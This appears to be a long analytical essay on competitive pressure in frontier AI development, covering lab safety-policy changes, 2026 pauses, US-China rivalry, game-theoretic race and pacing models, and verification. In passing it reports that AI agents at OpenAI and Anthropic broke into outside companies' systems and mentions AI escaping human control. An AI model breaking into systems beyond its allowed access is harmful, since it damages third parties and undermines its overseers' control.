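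In February 2026 Anthropic removed the general promise to pause. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In the current text, version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

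The remaining promises depend on the competition. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it believes it no longer has a significant lead.
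- If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay if it has to.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could also bear, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but may not delay.

None of these promises applies when a competitor is close behind and careless. In that case Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. This is the situation that creates the danger in the Armstrong model, and Anthropic's policy is in effect the strategy of the leading team in that model.

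The change has some merit. A promise to match rivals' precautions gives them a reason to be careful, which unconditional caution does not. But this works only if rivals believe the promise and can show Anthropic convincing evidence of their own safeguards. A promise that requires such evidence from every competitor at the frontier is also easy to escape, because a single secretive company is enough to void it.

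AI developers sometimes relax safety commitments without citing rivals as the reason. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security had to withstand, arguing that the models in question did not justify the extra protection. The argument is plausible, though it is unclear whether an approaching release date made it more persuasive.

### Slowing down anyway

OpenAI slowed down in 2026, although the simplest models of racing suggest that competition would prevent this. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, attributes the company's new caution to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement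 learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. Many research projects involving Astra also stopped until they could meet a tougher security standard. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources toward safety.

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

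These are real sacrifices. OpenAI says its pause puts it at a competitive disadvantage and argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that Altman had said in September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves.

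Still, OpenAI slowed down after an accident and a warning sign, while the race models are about the precautions developers take beforehand. Anthropic's announcement concerned general release, and a company that stops releasing models can still build them and use them in its own research. The pauses are good evidence that a developer will give up some speed when it is frightened. It is much less clear whether a developer would do so without a fright, or for as long as safety required.

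### Chinese developers

According to Sheehan, Chinese developers have a legal duty to register and test their models, and experts from industry, universities and government write the technical standards together. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that one such standard, TC260-003, requires developers to disclose certain information about their models. Besides information controls, the system now covers companion chatbots and the labeling of AI-generated content, and safeguards for AI agents are emerging.

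China also has voluntary frameworks, but fewer of them come from the leading companies. Zhipu signed the pledges AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the safety organization Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate agreement on every major kind of risk except privacy. However, they collected the documents in April 2024, before today's models existed, and we can't tell from shared concerns in documents how carefully anyone tests their models.

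The results that do exist, including those from Kimi K3's attempts at the simulated network attack, are not reassuring. Moonshot cannot recall published weights, so it needs testing before release more than a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

Chinese companies' safety record also reflects their regulation, expertise and supply of chips, not just their willingness to take risks. Chinese developers must undergo state tests that American developers could long avoid, but those tests grew out of concern about political content. American companies have put more work into dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, mostly by choice. Sheehan adds that technical research on frontier safety is a newer field in China. That would leave Chinese developers with less safety expertise even if they were in no hurry. A shortage of chips also limits safety work, because monitoring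 that takes a fifth of a company's computing power is hardest to sustain when the company has little to spare.

### China as an argument against rules

Like President Trump, Vice President JD Vance treats safety rules as a handicap in the contest with China. He said that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety", which Siddiqui and colleagues take as the clearest sign of the administration's change of tone.

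*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before a meeting with Xi Jinping, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added, "That is China's position also." But a few hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said that AI development must always remain under human control. That week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security.

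Trump had usually argued that America must not restrict itself while China remains unrestricted. This time he argued that neither country wanted rules. If that were true, China's attitude would no longer be a reason to fear falling behind, and the case against regulation would need another basis. Both arguments oppose regulation and use China as the justification. This is a reason for caution about counting every mention of China as a case of rivalry blocking a rule, though it does not prove that the fear of China is insincere.

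Several rules have also passed despite the rivalry. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which opponents had said would hand China the lead, but a year later the state adopted a lighter law, SB 53. New York passed the RAISE Act, and the European Union has its AI Act. GovAI notes that the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for all three. The laws now shape company frameworks in turn: OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations in California and Europe. Even the White House was planning by August 2026 to vet frontier models before wide release (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*).

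The American state laws mostly require a company to have a safety policy, publish it and report certain dangers, but they leave much of the policy's content to the company. Competition may therefore have affected how demanding the rules are more than whether they exist.

### Is safety too cheap to matter?

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that safety rules would add little to the cost of developing AI. He begins with METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, and estimates their yearly budgets at $5 million and $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries at big companies, he assumes that OpenAI could do the same work for $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so testing would add at most a thousandth to that cost.

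People at AI labs told Alexander that the real burden was complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, about 1 percent. He allows perhaps another 1 percent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits. At 2 percent in total, a United States with ten times China's computing power could train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of ten times as big. Alexander argues that the government's decisions about selling chips to China matter far more.

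The figure of one-thousandth assumes a very expensive training run. If the run cost $1 billion, the same tests would cost 2.5 percent as much as the run. That is still small, and Alexander's conclusion holds for everything in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as he describes them: publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers, testing for the ability to cause mass casualties, and telling the government the results. Concern about China does not justify opposing these measures on grounds of cost.

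The events of 2026 harmed safety on a different scale. As a rough assumption, the United States has ten times China's computing power and a seven-month lead.

| Measure | Cost | What remains of the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 0.1% of a $25 billion run | Almost exactly 10 times the computing power |
| The same tests, with staff time and delay | About 1% | 9.9 times |
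| Monitoring like OpenAI's, if it covered all work | About 20% | 8.3 times |
| A two-week halt to all development | Two weeks | Six and a half months |
| A six-month halt to all development | Six months | One month |

The halts in the table are harsher than anything OpenAI did, because it paused only part of its work, but they show how much the effect on the US lead depends on the kind of safety measure. Monitoring costs 200 times as much as Alexander's figure for testing and still leaves the United States far ahead, while a long halt uses up nearly all of its lead. Alexander sets pauses aside because most people who want one want China to pause too, but OpenAI's pause was unilateral. As *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* explains, OpenAI now also thinks that structured safety documentation should be in place before any frontier training run of the kind it put on hold continues.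 If the documents are not ready, the run waits, and nobody can say in advance for how long.

Alexander is right about tests and disclosure, but the pessimists are right about waiting. Some precautions also help a country compete. Alexander points out that the security measures in SB 53 guard against both Chinese spies stealing a company's models and an AI system trying to escape. A government worried about China has good reason to fund such measures. It has less reason to fund alignment research that delays a model and doesn't improve security against spies.

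### National or commercial rivalry

A two-week delay uses up about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead over China, but half of a four-week lead over another American lab. For precautions that take weeks, commercial rivalry at home is therefore probably a stronger direct pressure than competition with China.

The companies' own statements fit this reading. OpenAI's clause concerns "another frontier AI developer", and Anthropic's promises concern competitors in general. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman treat commercial and national competition as separate but overlapping. They say commercial competition drives progress and gives people choice, and they describe national competition in terms of countries' growing stake in having the most capable systems.

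National rivalry also affects safety indirectly, which may be just as important. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties govern all frontier developers, including its competitors. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes principles for legislation and a list of what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. If fear of China keeps Washington from adopting such rules, the commercial race continues. A Chinese lab can also directly weaken Anthropic's promise to match competitors' precautions. Once the lab is close to building a highly capable model, the promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence of that lab's safety as well.

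Nobody knows how large each effect is, but better data could narrow it down. Researchers could record how long each American developer tested its models and how it changed its safeguards, then compare the months after a strong Chinese release with the months after a strong American one. If testing shortened only after American releases, commercial rivalry would be the likelier cause. The summer of 2026 provides only one case, and it is almost useless for this comparison. OpenAI was slowing down a month after Kimi K3 appeared on July 16, which goes against both explanations, but the Hugging Face breach gave OpenAI a separate and urgent reason to stop.

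A comparison with developers in countries outside the great-power contest, such as France, would help a little to separate the effects of that contest from those of commercial rivalry, although these developers sell to many of the same customers and have far less money. It would be more revealing if the White House went ahead with vetting and applied it equally to every American frontier model, because no American company could then gain on another by skipping the tests. If officials still shortened the tests whenever a Chinese model came close, commercial rivalry between American labs could not easily explain it.

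## When rivals slow down to avoid a shared disaster

Three weeks before OpenAI described its slowdown in August 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow down together. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, in which its agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. The statement had more than 1,200 signers by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

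Pacing means deliberately slowing AI capability development so that safety work can keep up. Frontier lab employees signed an open letter asking for the ability to do this if necessary, but did not ask anyone to start. The Decoder pointed this out and noted that the signers did not all agree with one another. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, by the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints their request that the US government support joint work with other countries on technical and governance methods for deliberately slowing the whole frontier. The signers explained that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

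Amodei turned the idea into a plan on September 12. Two days later, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the heads of other large AI companies were backing him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The second is the Hugging Face breach, which worried him because a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could have caused a catastrophe.

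His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with an employee's access, a step Anthropic committed to without waiting for its rivals. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law gets in the way. Finally, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance. In his November follow-up, Amodei proposed a law that would include speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, but he still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable.

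Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one, because AI models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. But he believes an extra year or two of alignment work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing is worthwhile only if he is right, and both main formal models of pacing depend on the same assumption.

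### Objections to the call

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that everyone slow down. A slowdown on terms set by the leaders could protect their position. This is a good reason for someone other than Amodei to set the pace, but it doesn't show that the present pace is safe.

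Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead in his essay more than he demonstrates it. It is also unclear why Americans should expect to control their own AI if, as Amodei fears, AI might escape human control.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's safety standards are still badly inadequate. He also argues that the company draws others into the race to build superintelligence by racing to build it while urging care.

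The objection most relevant to great-power competition is in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. If AI developers are in that position, calls for restraint will fail no matter how many of their employees sign them. But the risk of a disaster that would ruin everyone changes the incentives, perhaps enough for rivals to slow down out of self-interest.

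### When self-interested rivals would wait

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, works out when rivals will slow down to avoid a shared disaster. In their model, two firms each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. Safety also advances, at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1, which raises the threshold up to which capability is harmless.

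Once the frontier passes that threshold, both firms face a hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has occurred yet. The hazard can grow as the frontier moves further past the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A pause does not remove the danger immediately, because existing systems stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

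A firm's profit grows at the rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at the rate *β* as its rival's capability rises. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at the rate *r*. Starting level with each other and exactly on the safety threshold, they can compare racing with pacing as follows:

1. If both pace forever, capability rises at the rate *g*, so profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*). There is no danger, and the profits are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) times the starting profit rate.
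2. If both race, profits grow at *α* − *β*, but a disaster may end them. Let *λ* be the constant hazard that would cost the racers as much as the changing one they actually face. Racing is then worth 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).
3. Joint pacing pays better than joint racing when *λ* is above (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). In other words, the hazard has to outweigh the extra growth that comes from racing.

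The paper's example uses *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.9. Joint pacing is then worth 0.40 and joint racing about 0.34, so both firms would rather pace. They would be indifferent at a hazard of 0.5.

That comparison shows which outcome the firms prefer, but not whether either outcome would last, since each firm controls only its own speed.

If both firms are pacing and one breaks away to race, its own capability sets the frontier. The danger is then the same as if both raced, and having a slower rival can only help its profits. The firm can therefore get at least the value of joint racing, so pacing collapses whenever joint racing is worth more than pacing. In the example, this happens when the hazard is below 0.5, the same threshold as before. Above 0.5, pacing can last because each firm expects that breaking away would lead its rival to race too.

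Suppose a firm faces a rival that will race whatever happens. If the firm slows down, the rival's capability keeps rising, so the firm gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of growth, which is 1.0 in the example instead of 0.5. In return, it gets safety only until the rival catches up. Racing therefore stays stable until the hazard reaches 1.0.

| Hazard (*λ*) | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What can last |
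|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Only pacing |

Between 0.5 and 1.0, both firms prefer to pace, but neither can bring pacing about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh describe a firm at the safety threshold with a small lead over a rival that always races. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then races, it gets 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing immediately. A leader that doesn't trust its rival to pace will therefore keep racing.

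When both firms would gain from pacing, they can always sustain it, because each can see what the other is doing and respond. This makes the situation not quite a prisoner's dilemma, though hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. In the middle zone, each firm lacks confidence that the other will hold back, which a credible agreement or an outside inspector could supply.

Below 0.5 the problem is worse, since the firms don't want to pace. They count only their own lost profits, while the public would also lose whatever the disaster destroyed. If one unit of time in the example is a decade, the firms discount the future at 30 percent a year and would race at a 4 percent yearly chance of disaster, which no regulator would accept for a power station. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some account of social losses.

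Besides making each system safer, faster safety research can make rivals more willing to wait, an effect that the earlier race models leave out. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, the upper limit of the middle zone falls from 1.0 to 0.8. Permanent racing then stops being stable, because a firm that keeps to the safe pace gives up less growth than before.

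If capability is already too far past the threshold, the harm from waiting for safety to catch up outweighs the benefit, and even firms willing to pace will race. In the paper's example, where the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the equations give a distance of about 0.65 for this point, which safety would take 1.3 units of time to cover. The model therefore gives some support to Amodei's urgency, since a firm that postpones pacing until the danger is obvious may by then be better off racing.

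The pacing strategy is also awkward for the leading firm, which has to give up its lead. The leader chooses when to stop and waits while the firm behind races to catch up. The two then advance together.

### The prize and the uncounted harm

Fudenberg and Koh show when pacing is possible, and Gan examines why labs race in the first place. In Gan's model, three labs complete the dangerous period in 18 months if they race and in 69 months if they follow a common rule. Two things explain the difference. Each lab competes for a commercial prize that is more likely to go to whoever arrives early, and each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds for the industry.

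Gan measures both by asking how much one more month of delay would have to reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, before a lab accepted the delay. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 12 percent over a year, which means an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, which just offsets the loss from getting their profits later. A racing lab requires a reduction of 8.3 points, or 33 times as much. Ignoring the harm to the other labs accounts for 0.5 points of that requirement, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5.

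The difference in risk is harder to divide up, because the answer depends on which cause Gan removes first.

| What Gan removes | Computing power spent on capability research | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (three labs race) | 50% | 75% |
| The contest for the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| The uncounted harm | 3.1% | 33% |
| Both (a common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

If the contest is removed first, its removal accounts for 91 percent of the fall from 75 to 6 percent. If the uncounted harm is removed first, removing the contest accounts for only 39 percent. The average is 65 percent. The two causes multiply each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private benefit of speed, including the better chance at the prize, three times as much weight relative to the hazard. Removing either cause would help a great deal, which is encouraging because policymakers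 may find one much easier to change than the other.

Few of these numbers come from observation. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that the prize makes up half of what the labs have at stake. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to match. The finding that the contest is strong is therefore partly built into the assumptions, and Gan says the same about how the 8.3 percent is divided. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk of catastrophe instead, the common rule still lowers the risk, to about 4 percent. But the contest's average share of the difference falls from 65 to 44 percent, so the claim that the prize is the main cause no longer holds.

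The common rule is also much harsher than anything Amodei has proposed. It nearly halts capability research, leaving it 0.06 percent of the labs' computing power. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the labs' best option would be to spend 7.7 percent on capability research. The period would then last 30 months, with a risk of 47 percent. That is probably a better guide to what a politically realistic slowdown could achieve in this model, and it would still be a large improvement on 75 percent.

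The benefit of waiting depends on another assumption, how fast safety research produces useful knowledge. In the baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two thirds. If it produced no useful knowledge, a slower pace would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following the common rule. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because a system that capable and still under control could help align its successors. The figures therefore omit any risk after that point.

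### One developer's restraint

OpenAI's partial pause and Anthropic's decision to hold back releases raise the question of what one company can achieve by slowing down alone. Gan makes one lab slow down and lets the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's capability research | Rivals' capability research | Risk if one lab holds back | Risk if all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
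| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even a near-halt by one lab achieves only 27 percent of what the same restriction would achieve if it applied to all three, mostly because each lab creates a third of the hazard. If the two rivals kept racing at 50 percent, the risk would still be about 61 percent. They slow down a little in response, which lowers it to 57 percent. The lab that nearly stops therefore removes most of its own share of the danger but has little influence on its rivals.

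In this model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is large relative to the rest of what they have at stake, but speed up if it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these cases, where rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown.

A voluntary agreement on speed would not hold in Gan's model either, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can sustain restraint without a government because they can watch their rivals and retaliate. Gan's labs can't do this, since each chooses one fixed share of computing power for the whole period. Real labs are somewhere in between, because they notice each other's releases quickly but learn much less about what their rivals are training. Gan is therefore probably too pessimistic about agreements with good monitoring. Fudenberg and Koh's main model is too optimistic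 when such monitoring is missing.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed an agreement with President Trump on September 29, 2026, two and a half weeks after Amodei's essay. The signatories to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Each promised four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are;
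- an internal team that checks the controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the results.

The promises are voluntary, and the Accord contains no penalties. Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers at the same event and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

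Gan finds that the Accord does not slow the race because it places no limit on speed. A lab that goes faster still improves its chance at the prize by as much as before. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but would not change this.

The Accord could still make the race safer. If the auditors persuaded every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the racing labs in Gan's model would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving none for serving customers. The risk would still fall from 75 to 54 percent, a bigger reduction than one lab achieves by almost stopping. Combining the same safety spending with a common rule would reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

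But the Accord does not require labs to spend five times as much on safety, and an audit can find that a company follows its own procedures without finding that the procedures are enough. Gan's model does not measure the quality of audits, so it cannot show how much they will help. Audits may be more useful for monitoring, which the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need in order to trust each other. Monitoring would require someone outside the company to see the results, and the Accord does not oblige anyone to publish them.

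Antitrust law is an obstacle to going further. The companies' agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and a joint agreement to slow down would raise more. This is why Amodei wants government support for coordination among companies. Congress could avoid the problem by limiting how fast every American developer moves. Such a limit would also be much closer to the common rule in Gan's model, although it could not bind Chinese labs.

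### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but states differ from firms in ways that change the results.

Competing firms can all profit from better AI, but military and political power is largely relative, so a gain for Washington tends to be a loss for Beijing. In the model, *β* is then almost as large as *α*. If *β* rises from 1 to 1.9 in the earlier example, the hazard above which both sides would prefer joint pacing falls from 0.5 to 0.05, because advancing together brings them almost nothing. The hazard at which racing stops being stable stays at 1.0. A purely strategic rivalry would therefore give the two governments more reason to want a mutual slowdown, but they would be no less likely to get stuck in a race that neither wants.

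A government counts harms that a company ignores, since its own citizens would be among the victims. This should make two rival states more careful than two rival firms. But a government that expects to lose its independence if it is defeated has more at stake than a company that would lose customers, which could make it more willing to take risks.

Two models from the earlier discussion of misjudged danger seem to conflict on whether rivals would slow down to avoid a shared disaster. In Tan's model of preemption, both sides rush ahead however terrible the catastrophe would be, while in Roussel and colleagues' model, a moratorium is worthwhile for both if they fear losing control of AI enough. A small example shows how both results can hold.

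Suppose winning is worth 10 to a state, losing −10, and a catastrophe −100. A joint pause or a tied race is worth 0, before counting the risk of catastrophe. That risk is 15 percent if either state races, the figure Roussel and colleagues use. The other values are invented. The table shows the results for the United States, and China's are the mirror image.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
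| United States pauses | 0 | −23.5 |
| United States races | −6.5 | −15 |

If China pauses, the United States does best by pausing too, because the expected loss from a 15 percent chance of catastrophe outweighs the value of victory. This self-interested moratorium works as long as the harm from a catastrophe would exceed about 57. If China races, the United States does better by 8.5 if it races too. Tan points out that the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect this decision. The advantage would still be 8.5 if the harm were a thousand or a million, because the United States faces the same 15 percent risk either way.

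The two states therefore have the same problem as firms in the middle zone, where either racing or pacing can last. Tan's point about timing suggests that a moratorium is much easier to start before either side believes the other is racing.

The argument for preemption also depends on a second racer adding no risk. Suppose instead that each country's program carries its own 15 percent risk, for a total of 28 percent when both race. If China raced, the United States would then get about −28 by racing too and −23.5 by pausing. Pausing would be better whatever China did.

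This second case is probably closer to the truth. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in separate accidents, and there would have been fewer such accidents if only one of those companies existed. Yet if the main danger came from AI that somebody will build within months anyway, one country's restraint would mostly change whose system caused the disaster. A government that believes this will find Tan's argument hard to reject.

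### Restraint that the other side can check

According to an analysis from a center at Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic concluded in a report that predates Amodei's essay that a pause by a single lab would accomplish much less than a joint one. Anthropic described a pause in which well-resourced labs in several countries would stop together, subject to effective verification. The Fudan center infers that both the United States and China would have to take part. Verification is harder to carry out than to propose, however, and whether either government would accept it depends on the details.

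A state needs to know whether it would catch a cheat soon enough to respond. Gan's companion paper on verified restraint between countries covers detection, response time and the cost of monitoring. Gan's main model gives a rough idea of why response time matters. In it, each month of head start multiplies a competitor's odds of winning by about 1.08. If two evenly matched rivals agree to slow down and one cheats for a month before the other notices and responds, the cheater's chance of winning rises from 50 to 52 percent. If it cheats for six months, its chance rises to 61 percent.

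Those figures are based on the assumption that arriving first helps but doesn't decide the outcome, as might be the case when customers can switch to a later model. If the first country to reach some level of capability could disable its rival's program, even a month of undetected cheating might be worth the risk, and no practical inspection scheme would be fast enough. The prospects for a verified slowdown therefore depend on how long each government thinks the advantage from a small lead would last.

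A country can sometimes check whether its rival has slowed down without the rival's permission. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an overview for general readers, divides the methods into those a country could use on its own and those that need both countries' consent. It ends with a scenario that combines the two kinds after a warning shot, an accident serious enough to frighten both governments but small enough to survive. A warning shot is a reasonable starting point, since the AI companies slowed down only after the Hugging Face breach. But it might come too late for the waiting strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, if capability had by then moved too far past what safety research could handle.

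States can also enforce an agreement more harshly than firms can. In the basic pacing model, a firm that breaks away risks only a return to racing. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals in which the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centers would keep the United States and China cooperating. Such a threat could deter cheating that the prospect of a renewed race would not. It would also make verification errors much more dangerous, because a government that mistook an ordinary data center for a secret training site could start a war.

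## Which kinds of information make a race safer

Most plans to make the AI race safer, including a slowdown that each side can verify, require rivals to share information. This information can be about each side's capabilities, how to make systems safe, or what has gone wrong, and each kind affects the race differently. Sharing news of failures is the easiest to defend. Sharing safety methods usually helps too, though it can tempt a rival to go faster. Knowing a rival's capabilities can make the race either safer or more dangerous.

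A single disclosure can contain more than one kind of information. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, it warned other developers about a failure and showed them how strong its unreleased models were.

### Knowing where the rival stands

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a race is safer when teams don't know their own capabilities or their rivals'. Suppose two such teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 1. Each expects to win half the time. If a team cuts its safety level by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, and a win is worth whatever safety level the team has chosen. But the cut also makes a win worth one point less in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. At a safety level of 50 percent, the gain equals the loss, so both teams stop there and the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

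When both teams can see both capabilities and enmity is 1, the leader's level of safety is only as high as its lead. The lead averages 0.33, so the average risk rises to 67 percent. This knowledge makes a quarter of races safer, because the lead is above 0.5 and the leader takes more care than it would have without it. In the rest, the teams learn that they are fairly close, and the leader cuts safety.

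| What each team knows | Average risk, capabilities from 0 to 1 | Average risk, capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak becomes reckless even if it knows nothing about its rivals' capabilities, because it can hope to win only by cutting corners. Every real developer knows more than the top row assumes, so in practice the choice is between keeping capabilities secret and revealing them. Revealing them never makes the race safer in these examples.

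That changes when luck also affects who wins. In the Armstrong model, the team with the best performance (capability minus safety) always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), that team is only more likely to win, and how much more likely depends on what the paper calls decisiveness. A state with a performance advantage of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65 percent at 6 and 88 percent at 20.

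In the main example (enmity of 0.9), revealing capabilities is riskier than secrecy when decisiveness is above 6 and safer when it is below. When decisiveness is high, a tiny advantage can decide the race, so two nearly level states that can see each other have a strong reason to cut safety. As luck matters more, the same cut adds less to a state's chance of winning, and both states quickly become more careful. States that cannot see each other respond more slowly, because they never know whether the race is close. When the result is almost pure luck, no state takes any risk, whatever it knows.

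The race for the atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States and Britain were much more confident that a bomb would work. The research became secret, spending rose sharply, and the United States went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. If AI development becomes similarly predictable near the end of the race, publishing each country's position in it will become more dangerous just as the stakes rise.

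Emery-Xu and colleagues also sort four historical cases by what the rivals knew and how far apart they were.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear program | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Capabilities public | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The missile race, with its imaginary "missile gap", is the best argument for openness. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" but offered no proof. By 1961, when the Americans learned how wrong their estimates had been, they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. But the launch of Sputnik, which was convincing public proof of a Soviet lead, pushed Eisenhower to hurry Vanguard, a delayed American satellite program.

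These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because the researchers picked them to fit its four boxes and because building more missiles is different from skipping precautions. If South Africa's neighbors lacked the means to compete, its secrecy may also have had little to do with the absence of a race.

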